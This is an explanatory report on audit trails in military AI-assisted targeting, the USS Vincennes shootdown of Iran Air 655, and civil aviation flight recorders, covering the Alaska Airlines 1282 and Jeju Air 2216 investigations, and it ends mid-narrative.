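# Audit records in military AI sensor-to-decision pipelines, and their extension to language models

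## How a military sensor-to-decision pipeline works and what its records are for

A sensor-to-decision pipeline is the sequence of people and machines that turns sensor data into a decision to act. In armed forces, this is usually a decision to use force. For example, a drone films a vehicle, software labels it, an analyst proposes it as a target, a commander approves the strike and a crew fires. AI now does some of the work at most of these steps. When a strike kills the wrong people, investigators have to establish what the camera recorded, how the software classified it, what each person knew and who agreed to the attack. They rely a little on people's memories but mostly on audit records, which are the evidence that people and machines stored at the time.

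### From detection to assessment

American doctrine divides the work into six steps, which soldiers call the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) describes the sequence for air operations, and the *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) still lists that publication as current. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the services, gives the inputs and outputs of each step, so it is a fair guide to what a record could hold.

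In the find step, sensors pick up something that meets the commander's criteria for a closer look. Staff may pursue it, pass it to a slower planning process, keep watching, discard it, or enter it on the no-strike list, a register of things that forces must not attack. To fix the target, they point more sensors at it until they have its identity, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long it will stay exposed. In the track step, they keep it under observation. If the sensors lose it, staff will probably have to repeat the fix.

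Most of the judgement happens in the fourth step, which doctrine calls "target". Staff check the object against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when forces may fire). They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. In the engage step, the crew must receive and understand the order, and checks on the target's identity continue during the attack. Assessment begins with a first look at the damage.

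A planned air strike goes through a tasking process that takes 72 to 96 hours. For a target that appears without warning, the whole sequence may have to finish in minutes, and the U.S. Air Force text warns that a shorter decision cycle raises the risk because staff have less time to coordinate. One armed drone can sometimes perform every step from find to assess, with a much shorter approval process. The person who can approve a strike also varies. A joint force commander can delegate approval to the air commander, who can pass it to the chief of an operations division, but some sensitive targets require approval from above the joint force commander. A record therefore needs to include any delegation, as well as the approver's name, to show that the approver had the authority.

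### Where AI enters

Much of the demand for AI comes from the volume of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide to the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites that figure and describes the use of AI at several of the six steps. Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets in live video. Other software fuses sources by putting drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map; one US command's system drew on 179 sources in 2024. An algorithm then ranks the available strike assets for a given target. Large language models, which generate text, answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and work through documents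 that users upload. A commander may end up reading a machine-written summary instead of the underlying reports.

Software can also make a target nomination, a proposal that forces consider an object or person for attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI describe systems that flag a person because their daily routine resembles that of existing suspects.

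The International Committee of the Red Cross study *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* describes a change in what military software displays. A simpler tool classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A more ambitious one reports 85 per cent confidence that it is a threatening enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. The second output combines several judgements that separate people used to make, and the person who receives it can do little except accept or refuse. It also removes the handovers at which those people might have recorded their judgements. Unless the software stores its intermediate results, nobody can audit them.

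All these tools are decision-support systems, which are software that analyses data and makes recommendations while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is defined by the Pentagon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches this supervised type to the academic phrase "human on the loop", and the weapons that the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous to "human in the loop".

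Blanchard and Bruun think the distinction matters because the two kinds of system cause harm in different ways. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a fighter, it will attack unless something prevents it. With decision support, the same error leads to an attack only if a person believes it and acts on it. That person may not catch the error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

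A single system can also serve as either decision support or an autonomous weapon. In the Patriot air-defence system's manual mode, the operator fires; in auto-fire mode, the system engages targets by itself. Investigators of a decision-support failure need to know what the operator saw and did, while after an autonomous attack they need to know the limits that people set beforehand, such as target types, area and duration. With a Patriot, they first need to know which mode was on.

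### The vocabulary of records

A log is a time-ordered list of events that a system writes as it runs. Engineers often keep logs to find faults, and an outsider may be unable to read them. An audit trail is a log kept so that an outsider can reconstruct who or what did each thing, when, on what basis and with whose authority. Its value depends partly on protection against later changes, which engineers provide with chains of digital fingerprints, called hashes. Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a piece of data or a model, such as which camera took an image, who cropped it, or which pictures trained the detector.

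Traceability has two meanings, and people in this field often use the word without saying which they mean. Operational traceability is the ability to follow one outcome, such as a particular strike, back through the events and inputs that produced it. Design traceability is the ability to follow each requirement for a system to the code and tests that satisfy it, and back again. A force can have one without the other. For example, it may have complete test documents for its detector but run it on a network that stores none of the detector's outputs.

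Accountability means that an identified actor must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Records support accountability but cannot create it, so even a perfect audit trail makes no one more accountable if no court, inspector or parliament can examine it.

### One vehicle in eight entries

Suppose that a drone films a truck at dawn. The details below are invented, and real systems will divide the entries differently.

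| Entry | What an investigator can establish | What the investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensor and time.** 06:14:09 UTC, drone 12, infrared camera, frame 88,412, position and altitude | What the camera recorded, when and from where | Any way to line the image up with other events; an old image can pass for a fresh one |
| **Model version and confidence score.** Detector 4.2: "rocket launcher" 0.85, "cargo truck" 0.11; alert threshold 0.70 | Which software labelled the truck, and how the alternatives scored | The chance to run the same frame through the same model |
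| **Sources fused.** Radio intercept from 05:50, 400 metres away; satellite image three days old; track lost for 40 seconds | What supported the label, and whether the sources were independent | Signs that staff counted one report twice, or that the drone followed a different truck after the gap |
| **Nomination.** 06:21, software ranks the truck first of 14 candidates; analyst A accepts | Whether a person or a machine proposed the target | The difference between an analyst's own finding and an accepted suggestion |
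| **Legal and collateral review.** No-strike list as of midnight; estimate of no civilian deaths; lawyer's advice; choice of missile | Which limits the reviewers checked and what harm they expected | The expectation, which is what the law judges |
| **Human approval.** 06:29:40, Colonel B, under delegated authority; summary open for 25 seconds, video unopened | Who decided, by what right and with what in view | A responsible person; blame spreads over a whole headquarters |
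| **Engagement.** Order sent and acknowledged 06:31; missile released 06:33; impact coordinates | Whether the crew hit the truck that the colonel approved | The difference between a bad decision and a bad shot |
| **Assessment.** 07:10, video of two bodies and a load of steel pipe; no launcher | What the strike did, compared with the estimate | The discovery of the error |

The truck was carrying drilling pipe. An investigator works backwards from the last entry, which is operational traceability in practice. The impact coordinates match the approved target, so the crew did what the colonel ordered. The drone may have picked up another truck during the 40-second gap, and the investigator can check this only by comparing the stored frames from before and after the gap. Engineers can then replay the first frame by running detector 4.2 again on the recorded input. If it returns 0.85 again, they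 can look for the fault in the model or its training pictures, and worry less about a corrupted transmission.

A score of 0.85 describes how well the image fits the model's learned pattern for a launcher, and it need not mean that 85 of every 100 vehicles with that score are launchers. The chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher also depends on how rare launchers are. If five of 1,000 vehicles on a road are launchers, a detector that catches 85 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other vehicles will flag about four launchers and ten ordinary vehicles. A flagged vehicle then has roughly a 30 per cent chance of being a launcher. An investigator cannot work this out from a logged score of 0.85 alone. If the log also records the model version, the investigator can use it to find the test results that give the detector's error rates.

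The entries also need a common identifier, such as a single track number for the truck from the first frame to the last. Without it, somebody has to guess which of the eight logs, kept in several offices, belong together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for records to be combined in a similar way, writing that combat assessment needs detailed inputs from every earlier phase of targeting, including collateral damage estimates, tasking orders and mission reports. They want to learn whether the attack achieved its military aim, but the staff already needs much of what an outside investigator would want.

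### What the law asks a force to show

Under the law of armed conflict, the legality of an attack depends on what people knew and did beforehand, which is very hard to show afterwards from memory. The law does not, however, require anyone to log a detector's output. The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts the basic rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law.

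Distinction means that forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. In the truck case, the evidence for that judgement is the images, the label and the fused sources. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test uses the harm and advantage expected before the attack, so two civilian deaths do not prove a breach, and an attack that kills no one may still have been unlawful. The standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, so a collateral estimate recorded with its inputs and time of writing is better evidence than any later reconstruction.

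Under the duty of precaution, planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military. What was feasible depends on circumstances that can change within hours, such as whether a second drone was free or whether the strike could have waited ten minutes. The ICRC holds that commanders must assess information from all available sources, and that relying on a single decision-support output is unlikely to satisfy this requirement. It also points out that slowing down, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. Colonel B's 25 seconds and unopened video would matter a great deal here but would not settle the case, because the colonel might have watched the same video on another screen.

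Under command responsibility, superiors are responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, insist that this holds regardless of the technology used or how autonomous it is. In a headquarters that uses AI, a superior might have reason to know because of a report that staff approve strikes on people they have reason to think are civilians. The audit trail then has to record who received that report and what they did about it, as well as the strike itself.

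The Geneva Conventions of 1949 also oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected persons, and to bring them to trial. Customary law adds a duty to investigate war crimes that a state's own forces may have committed. Even when a force believes it made an honest mistake, which is often not a crime, it can only rule out recklessness by investigating, and investigators need evidence to examine.

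### Four uses of one record

An engineer looking for causes will ask for the frame, the model version and the means of replay, and may not care about names. The error with the truck probably had more than one cause: a detector that had seen few pictures of drilling pipe, an outdated satellite image and a hurried approval. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that targeting errors in such systems tend to come as a linked series, so sorting them into human error and machine error misdescribes them.

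Assigning responsibility requires other evidence: identities, authority, and what each person knew or intended. Legal scholars disagree about accidents for which nobody can be punished. Kevin Jon Heller argues that an accident with an autonomous weapon leaves no worse a gap in responsibility than a soldier's honest mistake, which criminal law does not punish either. Bo accepts that the gap already exists but argues that it need not be tolerated, and she wants the rules on war crimes to take account of the whole system of people and machines. Her approach would make the records of programmers and trainers relevant alongside those of the colonel. It would also worsen an old problem, because people who expect punishment have a reason to write less down, which makes causes harder to find.

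To correct the system, its developers need records of the nominations that analysts rejected and the detections that proved right, as well as the bad strike, because calculating an error rate requires both the number of errors and the total. They also need design traceability to find which requirement and which test failed to prevent the error with the pipe. Assaad and Dorsey want auditability to be a requirement from the design stage, and again in target development, validation, engagement and post-strike assessment. Starting early is sensible because engineers can add a missing field to future logs but cannot recover data that was never recorded.

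The families of the two dead want to know who fired, why, whether it was a mistake and whether anyone will admit it. Confidence scores would mean little to them, and a force will keep most of the file secret to protect its sensors and methods. The families can receive a plain account, perhaps with compensation. They cannot check the account themselves, so its value to them depends on whether someone outside the chain of command has read the full audit trail and can confirm it.

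## USS Vincennes in 1988, where recordings contradicted the crew

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an aircraft that its crew took for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. Several sailors told investigators that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship. The ship's computer tapes showed that it had climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it.

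Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects radar, computers, display consoles and missiles. Aegis could follow many aircraft at once but could not identify their type. People made that judgement, and the captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key, so Aegis served as a decision-support system that morning.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, a staff officer at US Central Command, arrived in Bahrain two days later to investigate. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), compares the crew's testimony with the taped data minute by minute.

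### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was protecting tankers in the Gulf. At 06:43 UTC Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats. The airliner took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airport that the Iranian military also used. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

| Time (UTC) | On the tapes | In the ship's combat information centre |
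|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away; civilian transponder code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles; 2,500 feet; 232 knots | The identification supervisor has looked at the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 40 miles; 4,000 feet; 303 knots | The crew broadcasts its first warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles; 6,160 feet; 334 knots | The supervisor reports a military transponder code; an operator relabels the track "F-14"; one of the ship's guns jams |
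| 06:51 | 29 miles; 7,000 feet; 350 knots | Rogers tells headquarters that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and Rogers raises a hand |
| 06:52 | 20 miles; 10,000 feet; 360 knots | Rogers holds fire; two operators later recall the altitude falling |
| 06:53 | 16 miles; 11,230 feet; 371 knots | Rogers's air-defence adviser hears repeated reports of falling altitude; one operator later recalls 7,700 feet |
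| 06:54 | 10 miles; 12,950 feet; 385 knots at launch | The supervisor later recalls 7,800 feet, 445 knots and a descent |

The missiles hit at a range of eight miles and an altitude of 13,500 feet.

A radar fault is an unlikely explanation for the climb, because the tapes also recorded the altitude transmitted by the airliner's own transponder. That altitude rose throughout and was 12,900 feet three seconds before impact. For most of the flight, the crew read these figures correctly. Their radio warnings gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, and each figure matched the tapes. The pilot never answered, and Fogarty thought he was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency.

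### What the tapes corrected

A courier took the tapes off the ship on 5 July under a documented chain of custody. Engineers at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, copied them and lost less than 1 per cent of one unimportant tape. The copies let them recover each track's position, speed and transponder code second by second, and see which buttons many of the operators had pressed.

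Without the tapes, the false account might well have gone uncorrected. That afternoon the crew had reported shooting down an F-14 that was at 7,800 feet and descending at 445 knots. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor.

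No other ship supplied data tapes, and Iran had not handed over the flight recorder or the wreckage. Sailors on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, remembered the aircraft climbing, but without the recordings from Vincennes, Fogarty would have had only one crew's word against another's. Several witnesses on Vincennes agreed with each other, but they had been listening to one another over the ship's internal voice circuits, and Crowe doubted that they had reached their conclusions independently.

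The tapes also showed where one of the false memories came from. A supervisor recalled the aircraft being at 7,800 feet at a range of six miles. It did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell toward the sea.

Fogarty had more trouble explaining why people had reported a descent before the ship fired its missiles. He asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist and, based on their advice, suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that sailors who were sure they faced an F-14 unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack. He also thought the tactical information coordinator, the petty officer who made most of the reports, might have misread his console or called out ranges that others took for altitudes.

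In *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, Roberts (1992) objects that this was speculation that later readers treated as a finding. Five psychologists told Congress, based on the report and its endorsements, that stress had contributed to the disaster, and Congress then funded research on decisions under stress. Yet according to Rogers's memoir, the medical team had called it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would all misread their displays in the same way.

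The missing evidence was mostly speech. Aegis taped the external radio circuits but not the internal ones, so nobody can replay the first report of a descent or establish who made it. The engineers also could not extract the display data for the consoles of Rogers and his two senior officers. As a result, the record was most complete for the junior operators and weakest for Rogers, who decided to fire.

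### How correct data misled the captain

Rogers watched large screens, each 42 inches square, that showed tracks as symbols with lines for course and speed. Operators could add a short text label to a track, and one of them had typed "F-14". The screens could not show altitude in real time. To see it, someone had to select the track and read the figures on a small console display. Rogers was occupied with the gunboats and preferred to leave those figures to his operators, so he received the altitude by voice.

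His air-defence adviser had one of the small displays in front of him. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the report that a quick look would have shown the altitude increasing. The adviser told investigators he had no reason to doubt the people reporting to him. This was nearly the reverse of automation bias, since he trusted his colleagues and did not check a correct machine reading.

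The military transponder code had a different cause. When the airliner took off, the identification supervisor selected it and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device he used to read transponder codes covered a fixed area that did not move with the selected aircraft, so it stayed on Bandar Abbas after the airliner had left. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, helped by unusual atmospheric conditions that carried signals further than normal. The supervisor attributed this genuine signal to the airliner, but the main Aegis computer, which tied each code to a track, never held a military code for the airliner.

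The airliner's track number, which the ships shared over a data link, also changed. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, but Sides had entered it as 4131. Aegis identified the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131 without alerting the operators. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis that drew on interviews with Rogers, traces the later use of 4474. A destroyer in the Gulf of Oman happened to give that number to a descending American A-6 attack jet, and the data link carried the entry to Vincennes. When Rogers then asked what 4474 was doing, somebody typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and read out the jet's figures.

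Cox (2018), director of the Navy's history command, accepts this version in *The Fog of War* and says that the report Rogers received was true "but for the wrong aircraft". The tapes support part of it. At 06:52 one console had track 4474 selected for five seconds, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots, and the airliner never flew close to that fast. But the distant jet was at 11,900 feet in that reading, the claim of a descent rests largely on Rogers's account, and no recording of his question exists. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the link because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131, but this does not rule out the theory, which concerns the old number, 4474.

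Aegis also gave the airliner an internal storage number that stayed the same from detection to impact. An engineer with the tapes could use it to follow the aircraft throughout, but the operators could not see it. They had to make decisions using a track number that had been reassigned to a different aircraft.

Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, saw much the same information through the data link. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he recalls judging the aircraft harmless because it was slow, climbing and giving off no radar signals. He did not tell Rogers because he assumed the crew of an Aegis cruiser knew something he didn't.

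### Who answered for it

Fogarty signed his report on 28 July, 25 days after the attack. He recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the supposed threat and deciding to fire, and Fogarty judged that he had acted prudently given what he was told. Fogarty also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

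Crist issued one mild sanction, a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for failing to make sure that his information was accurate. Crowe did not think the adviser was culpable, and argued that such letters were supposed to be private and that publicity had made this impossible. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the letter withdrawn. Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, at the end of his tour.

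The two commanders also disagreed about how much the false altitude had mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, given the aircraft's silence, its course towards the ship and the lack of time. Rogers testified that it was one piece of information among many. Although the tapes prove that the reports were wrong, they cannot show what Rogers would have done if he had been told the correct altitude.

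Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to make the transponder reader follow the selected track. He also wanted crews to train with simulated airliner traffic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

Fogarty served on Crist's staff, so he was investigating forces under his own superior's command. Independent accident investigation in civil aviation is meant to avoid this arrangement. Critics have attacked the inquiry's omissions. The public version of Fogarty's report did not mention that Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters in pursuit of the gunboats. Crowe had said the ship was in international waters and later admitted this was wrong.

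The investigation report also left out a more damaging fact recorded on the tapes. At 06:39, Rogers asked for permission to fire on the gunboats, reporting that they were closing on his ships, and he received it at 06:41. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the Aegis data show that the boats did not turn towards Vincennes until 06:42. That time became public only when Crowe mentioned it to a congressional committee in 1992. The Navy had used the tapes to correct its sailors' accounts of the airliner, but outsiders had to wait four years for a fact that undercut the captain's case for starting the gun battle. They could not have found it themselves because the Navy held the tapes.

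Carlson says he told the investigators that the ships together had enough information to prevent the attack, but that the report did not address this. Roberts adds that a short deadline and a small team probably left gaps, and cites press reports that investigators never interviewed the commanders aboard the aircraft carrier or the officer in charge of surface warfare in Bahrain.

Fogarty and Crowe both partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle, and Crowe thought Iran bore the main responsibility. Iran brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989 (*Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, International Court of Justice, 1996). The case could have put the American account before judges outside the chain of command, but the two governments settled in February 1996.

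In the *Settlement Agreement* published by the International Court of Justice, the United States called the incident a "terrible human tragedy" and expressed deep regret. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996), which handled wider financial disputes between the two countries, recorded the US payment as $61.8 million, part of a general settlement of $131.8 million. The payment was about $213,000 for each person killed. The United States paid without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. The International Court of Justice removed the case from its list without ruling on whether the attack was lawful.

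## Flight recorders in civil aviation

Airliners carry two recorders built to survive a crash, commonly called black boxes. The flight data recorder stores measurements of the aircraft, such as its speed and the position of its controls, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the sound in the cockpit. American regulators first required flight data recording in 1958, and the system built since then is probably the most developed set of operational records in existence. Unlike the US Navy's arrangements in 1988, it preserves what the crew said to one another and gives the recordings to investigators from outside the organisation that flew the aircraft.

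### What the recorders capture

US airlines must follow 14 CFR 121.344, which lists 91 parameters, the quantities and settings that a flight data recorder stores. Under the current text, published in eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, an airliner built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88, and a Boeing 737 must also record the other three, which concern its rudder. Some parameters are required only if the aircraft already has a source for the information. The recorders of 1958 captured only five parameters, on metal foil or wire, according to PlaneFYI's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*. By 1987 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, required 6, 11 or 17, depending on the aircraft.

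The modern list lets investigators distinguish the pilot's inputs from the aircraft's response. It includes the force on the control column, the column's movement, and the movement of the tail surface that the column controls. If the column moved and the surface did not, the fault probably lies between them. The list also includes the autopilot's mode, so investigators know whether a person or a machine was flying. The recorder also stores the format of some cockpit displays, but not the picture.

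All of this is recorded as raw values, so the airline has to keep the documents that explain how to convert them into feet, knots or degrees. Someone must also have checked the recorded values against the real ones.

The voice recorder supplies much of the evidence about why the crew acted as they did. Its main microphone usually sits on the overhead panel between the pilots. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that the recorder picks up radio calls, conversation and warnings, and also engine noise and clicks that investigators can use to work out engine speed or when the landing gear came down. They can also hear whether the crew were tired, distracted or unaware of a problem.

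The ED-112A specification from the European standards body EUROCAE sets out crash-survival tests for flight recorders. The recorder's memory has to withstand violent impact, fire, pressure and immersion in seawater. These tests cover only data already stored, so a recorder that passes them may still stop recording before the end of the flight.

### From two hours to 25

The first cockpit voice recorders, in 1966, kept 30 minutes of sound. Later ones kept two hours and then recorded over the oldest part. This works well after a catastrophic crash, because the loss of power stops the recorder and preserves the last two hours. After a near miss, the power stays on, so the recorder keeps running and records over the sound from the incident.

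In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where other aircraft were waiting. It descended to 100 feet and flew over two of them before climbing. By the time the airline understood how serious this was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the audio from the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, therefore had no recording of the pilots saying what they thought they were looking at. In 2018 it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require voice recorders that hold 25 hours of audio on new aircraft.

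The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had already adopted a 25-hour standard for cockpit voice recorders on large new commercial aircraft in 2016. In the United States, Congress set deadlines for airliners in 2024, and the FAA added other aircraft in February 2026. The US dates below come from the FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, and the European date comes from the FAA's rule.

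| Where | Aircraft | When 25 hours becomes compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Airliners built on or after 16 May 2025 | Already in force |
| United States | Airliners built earlier | 16 May 2030 |
| United States | Aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with up to 29 passenger seats, outside airline service | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| United States | Lighter aircraft that must carry a voice recorder, outside airline service | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
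| European Union | Aircraft above 27,000 kg | If built after 1 January 2021 |

An older American airliner can therefore fly with a two-hour recorder for more than three more years, mostly because refitting is expensive. A 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a new aircraft, while the FAA estimated that equipping the existing US fleet would cost about $582 million for the devices alone. The FAA left refitting out of its own rule, partly because Congress had already ordered it for airliners.

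### The bargain over blame

ICAO publishes its standards as annexes to an international convention. Annex 6, on the operation of aircraft, makes flight recorders compulsory. Under Annex 13, which covers accident investigation, the state where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation through an authority that is supposed to be independent. The states that registered, designed or built the aircraft may send representatives. Investigators must produce a preliminary report within 30 days, and ICAO encourages a final one within 12 months, according to The Korea Times (2025).

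Annex 13 also makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole purpose of an investigation and rules out assigning blame or liability. States may not release cockpit voice recordings for other purposes unless a designated authority, such as a court, decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

The argument for these limits is that recording works only if the people in the cockpit accept it. A pilot who expects the tape to reach a prosecutor or an employer has a reason to say less. Two pilots coordinate largely by talking, so this could also make the flight more dangerous. When the FAA proposed 25-hour recording, 37 commenters raised concerns about privacy. The Teamsters union warned that crews might censor themselves, and several pilots feared that a longer recording would expose unrelated conversations from flights before the accident.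 These are plausible predictions, but the comments that the FAA summarises include no measurements of crews speaking less.

The FAA replied that its regulations already forbid it to use voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, and that nobody had reported it doing so improperly. It added that it has no control over a recording after returning the device to the airline. The Independent Pilots Association complained that some countries use recordings in criminal cases, contrary to Annex 13. Pilots are therefore fairly well protected from the American regulator, but less so from an employer or a foreign prosecutor.

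Victims and their families object that limits on the use of recordings may keep the best evidence of negligence out of court. The court must then rely more on witnesses' memories, which were badly wrong aboard the USS Vincennes. Families must also take the official account on trust. Defenders of the limits can answer that investigators publish their findings and that courts may gather other evidence.

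The disagreement is about whether disclosure would cause more deaths by reducing candour than it would prevent by increasing accountability. Annex 13 leaves that judgement to each state, case by case. This is awkward when the state may be partly at fault, for example because it approved the airport.

### Alaska Airlines 1282: an overwritten tape and a missing form

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,830 feet, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that the four bolts that should have held the plug were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug had moved upwards by fractions of an inch over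 earlier flights until it came free.

The data recorder gave investigators about 68 hours of measurements. The voice recorder was undamaged too, but it held only two hours of audio and kept running after the landing. Under the airline's manual, the pilots should have cut its power at the circuit breaker, but they did not. By the time mechanics did so, the oldest remaining audio was from about 1 hour 20 minutes after the plug came off.

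The loss of the recording mattered because the captain and a flight attendant had tried several times to speak over the interphone and failed. Wind noise may explain this, but so might the equipment or the crew's training, and each cause would need a different remedy. The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were harmed by overwriting. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. At Alaska Airlines, dispatchers and maintenance controllers now share responsibility with pilots for saving the recording.

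A second record was missing at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Company rules required anyone who undid a part that had already passed inspection to create a removal record, a form that lists the steps for putting the part back and requires an inspector to sign. In September 2023 somebody opened the plug so that a contractor could replace five faulty rivets, but nobody created a removal record. The next evening somebody closed the plug without its bolts, and no inspector checked it because no form called for an inspection.

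Investigators reconstructed the work from emails, time cards, badge logs and text messages. On 17 September someone wrote in a factory tracking system that a removal record had to come first. An entry at 7:00 the next morning recorded that a mechanic was opening the door. A photograph that an employee sent at about 18:39 on 19 September shows the plug closed and three of the bolts missing; the fourth position is not visible. Badge logs show that five members of the door team were at the aircraft the morning the plug was opened, but all of them said they did not know who had opened it. Factory video might have identified the person, but Boeing kept it for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the plug was opened.

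Some of the paperwork that did exist was unreliable. A contract mechanic had stamped the rivets as replaced when they had only been painted over, and said he had confused the aircraft with another. On 20 September an inspector signed off the area after checking that every listed step had a signature. Her job at that point did not include looking at the aircraft. Boeing's instructions on removal records were more than 50 pages long, and Boeing or the FAA raised 16 compliance problems involving them between 2018 and 2023.

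The data recorder had an advantage over the removal record because it starts automatically. The removal record depends on the person doing the work to fill it in, and if that person skips it, every later check that relies on it can still pass. Several entries in a targeting file, including the legal review and the reasons for approval, are more like the removal record because a person has to write them.

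The missing name hindered accountability more than prevention. Investigators could not establish whether the person who opened the plug had enough training, but they could still conclude that Boeing's training, guidance and oversight were inadequate and that the FAA had supervised the company ineffectively. They also recommended that Boeing finish certifying a new plug design that will stop workers from fitting the cabin wall over an unsecured plug. A court trying to hold an individual responsible would have much less evidence to use.

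Boeing took part in the investigation, as manufacturers normally do, under rules that barred it from releasing evidence without permission. In June 2024 a Boeing vice president told reporters that the company knew which crew had closed the plug. Two days later the NTSB stopped sharing new evidence with Boeing. At a hearing in August the same executive agreed that the interviews had not identified who closed it. The NTSB could cut off Boeing's access because it ran the investigation.

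### Jeju Air 2216: four minutes without a recording

On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 crashed at Muan in South Korea, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. The Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025) gives the sequence of events. At 08:57:50 the control tower warned the pilots about birds. At 08:58:50, with the aircraft at 498 feet, both recorders stopped. Six seconds later the pilots declared an emergency, reporting a bird strike as they broke off the landing. They turned back and landed on the same runway from the opposite direction, with the landing gear retracted. The aircraft slid off the end of the runway and, at 09:02:57, hit an embankment that held navigation antennas.

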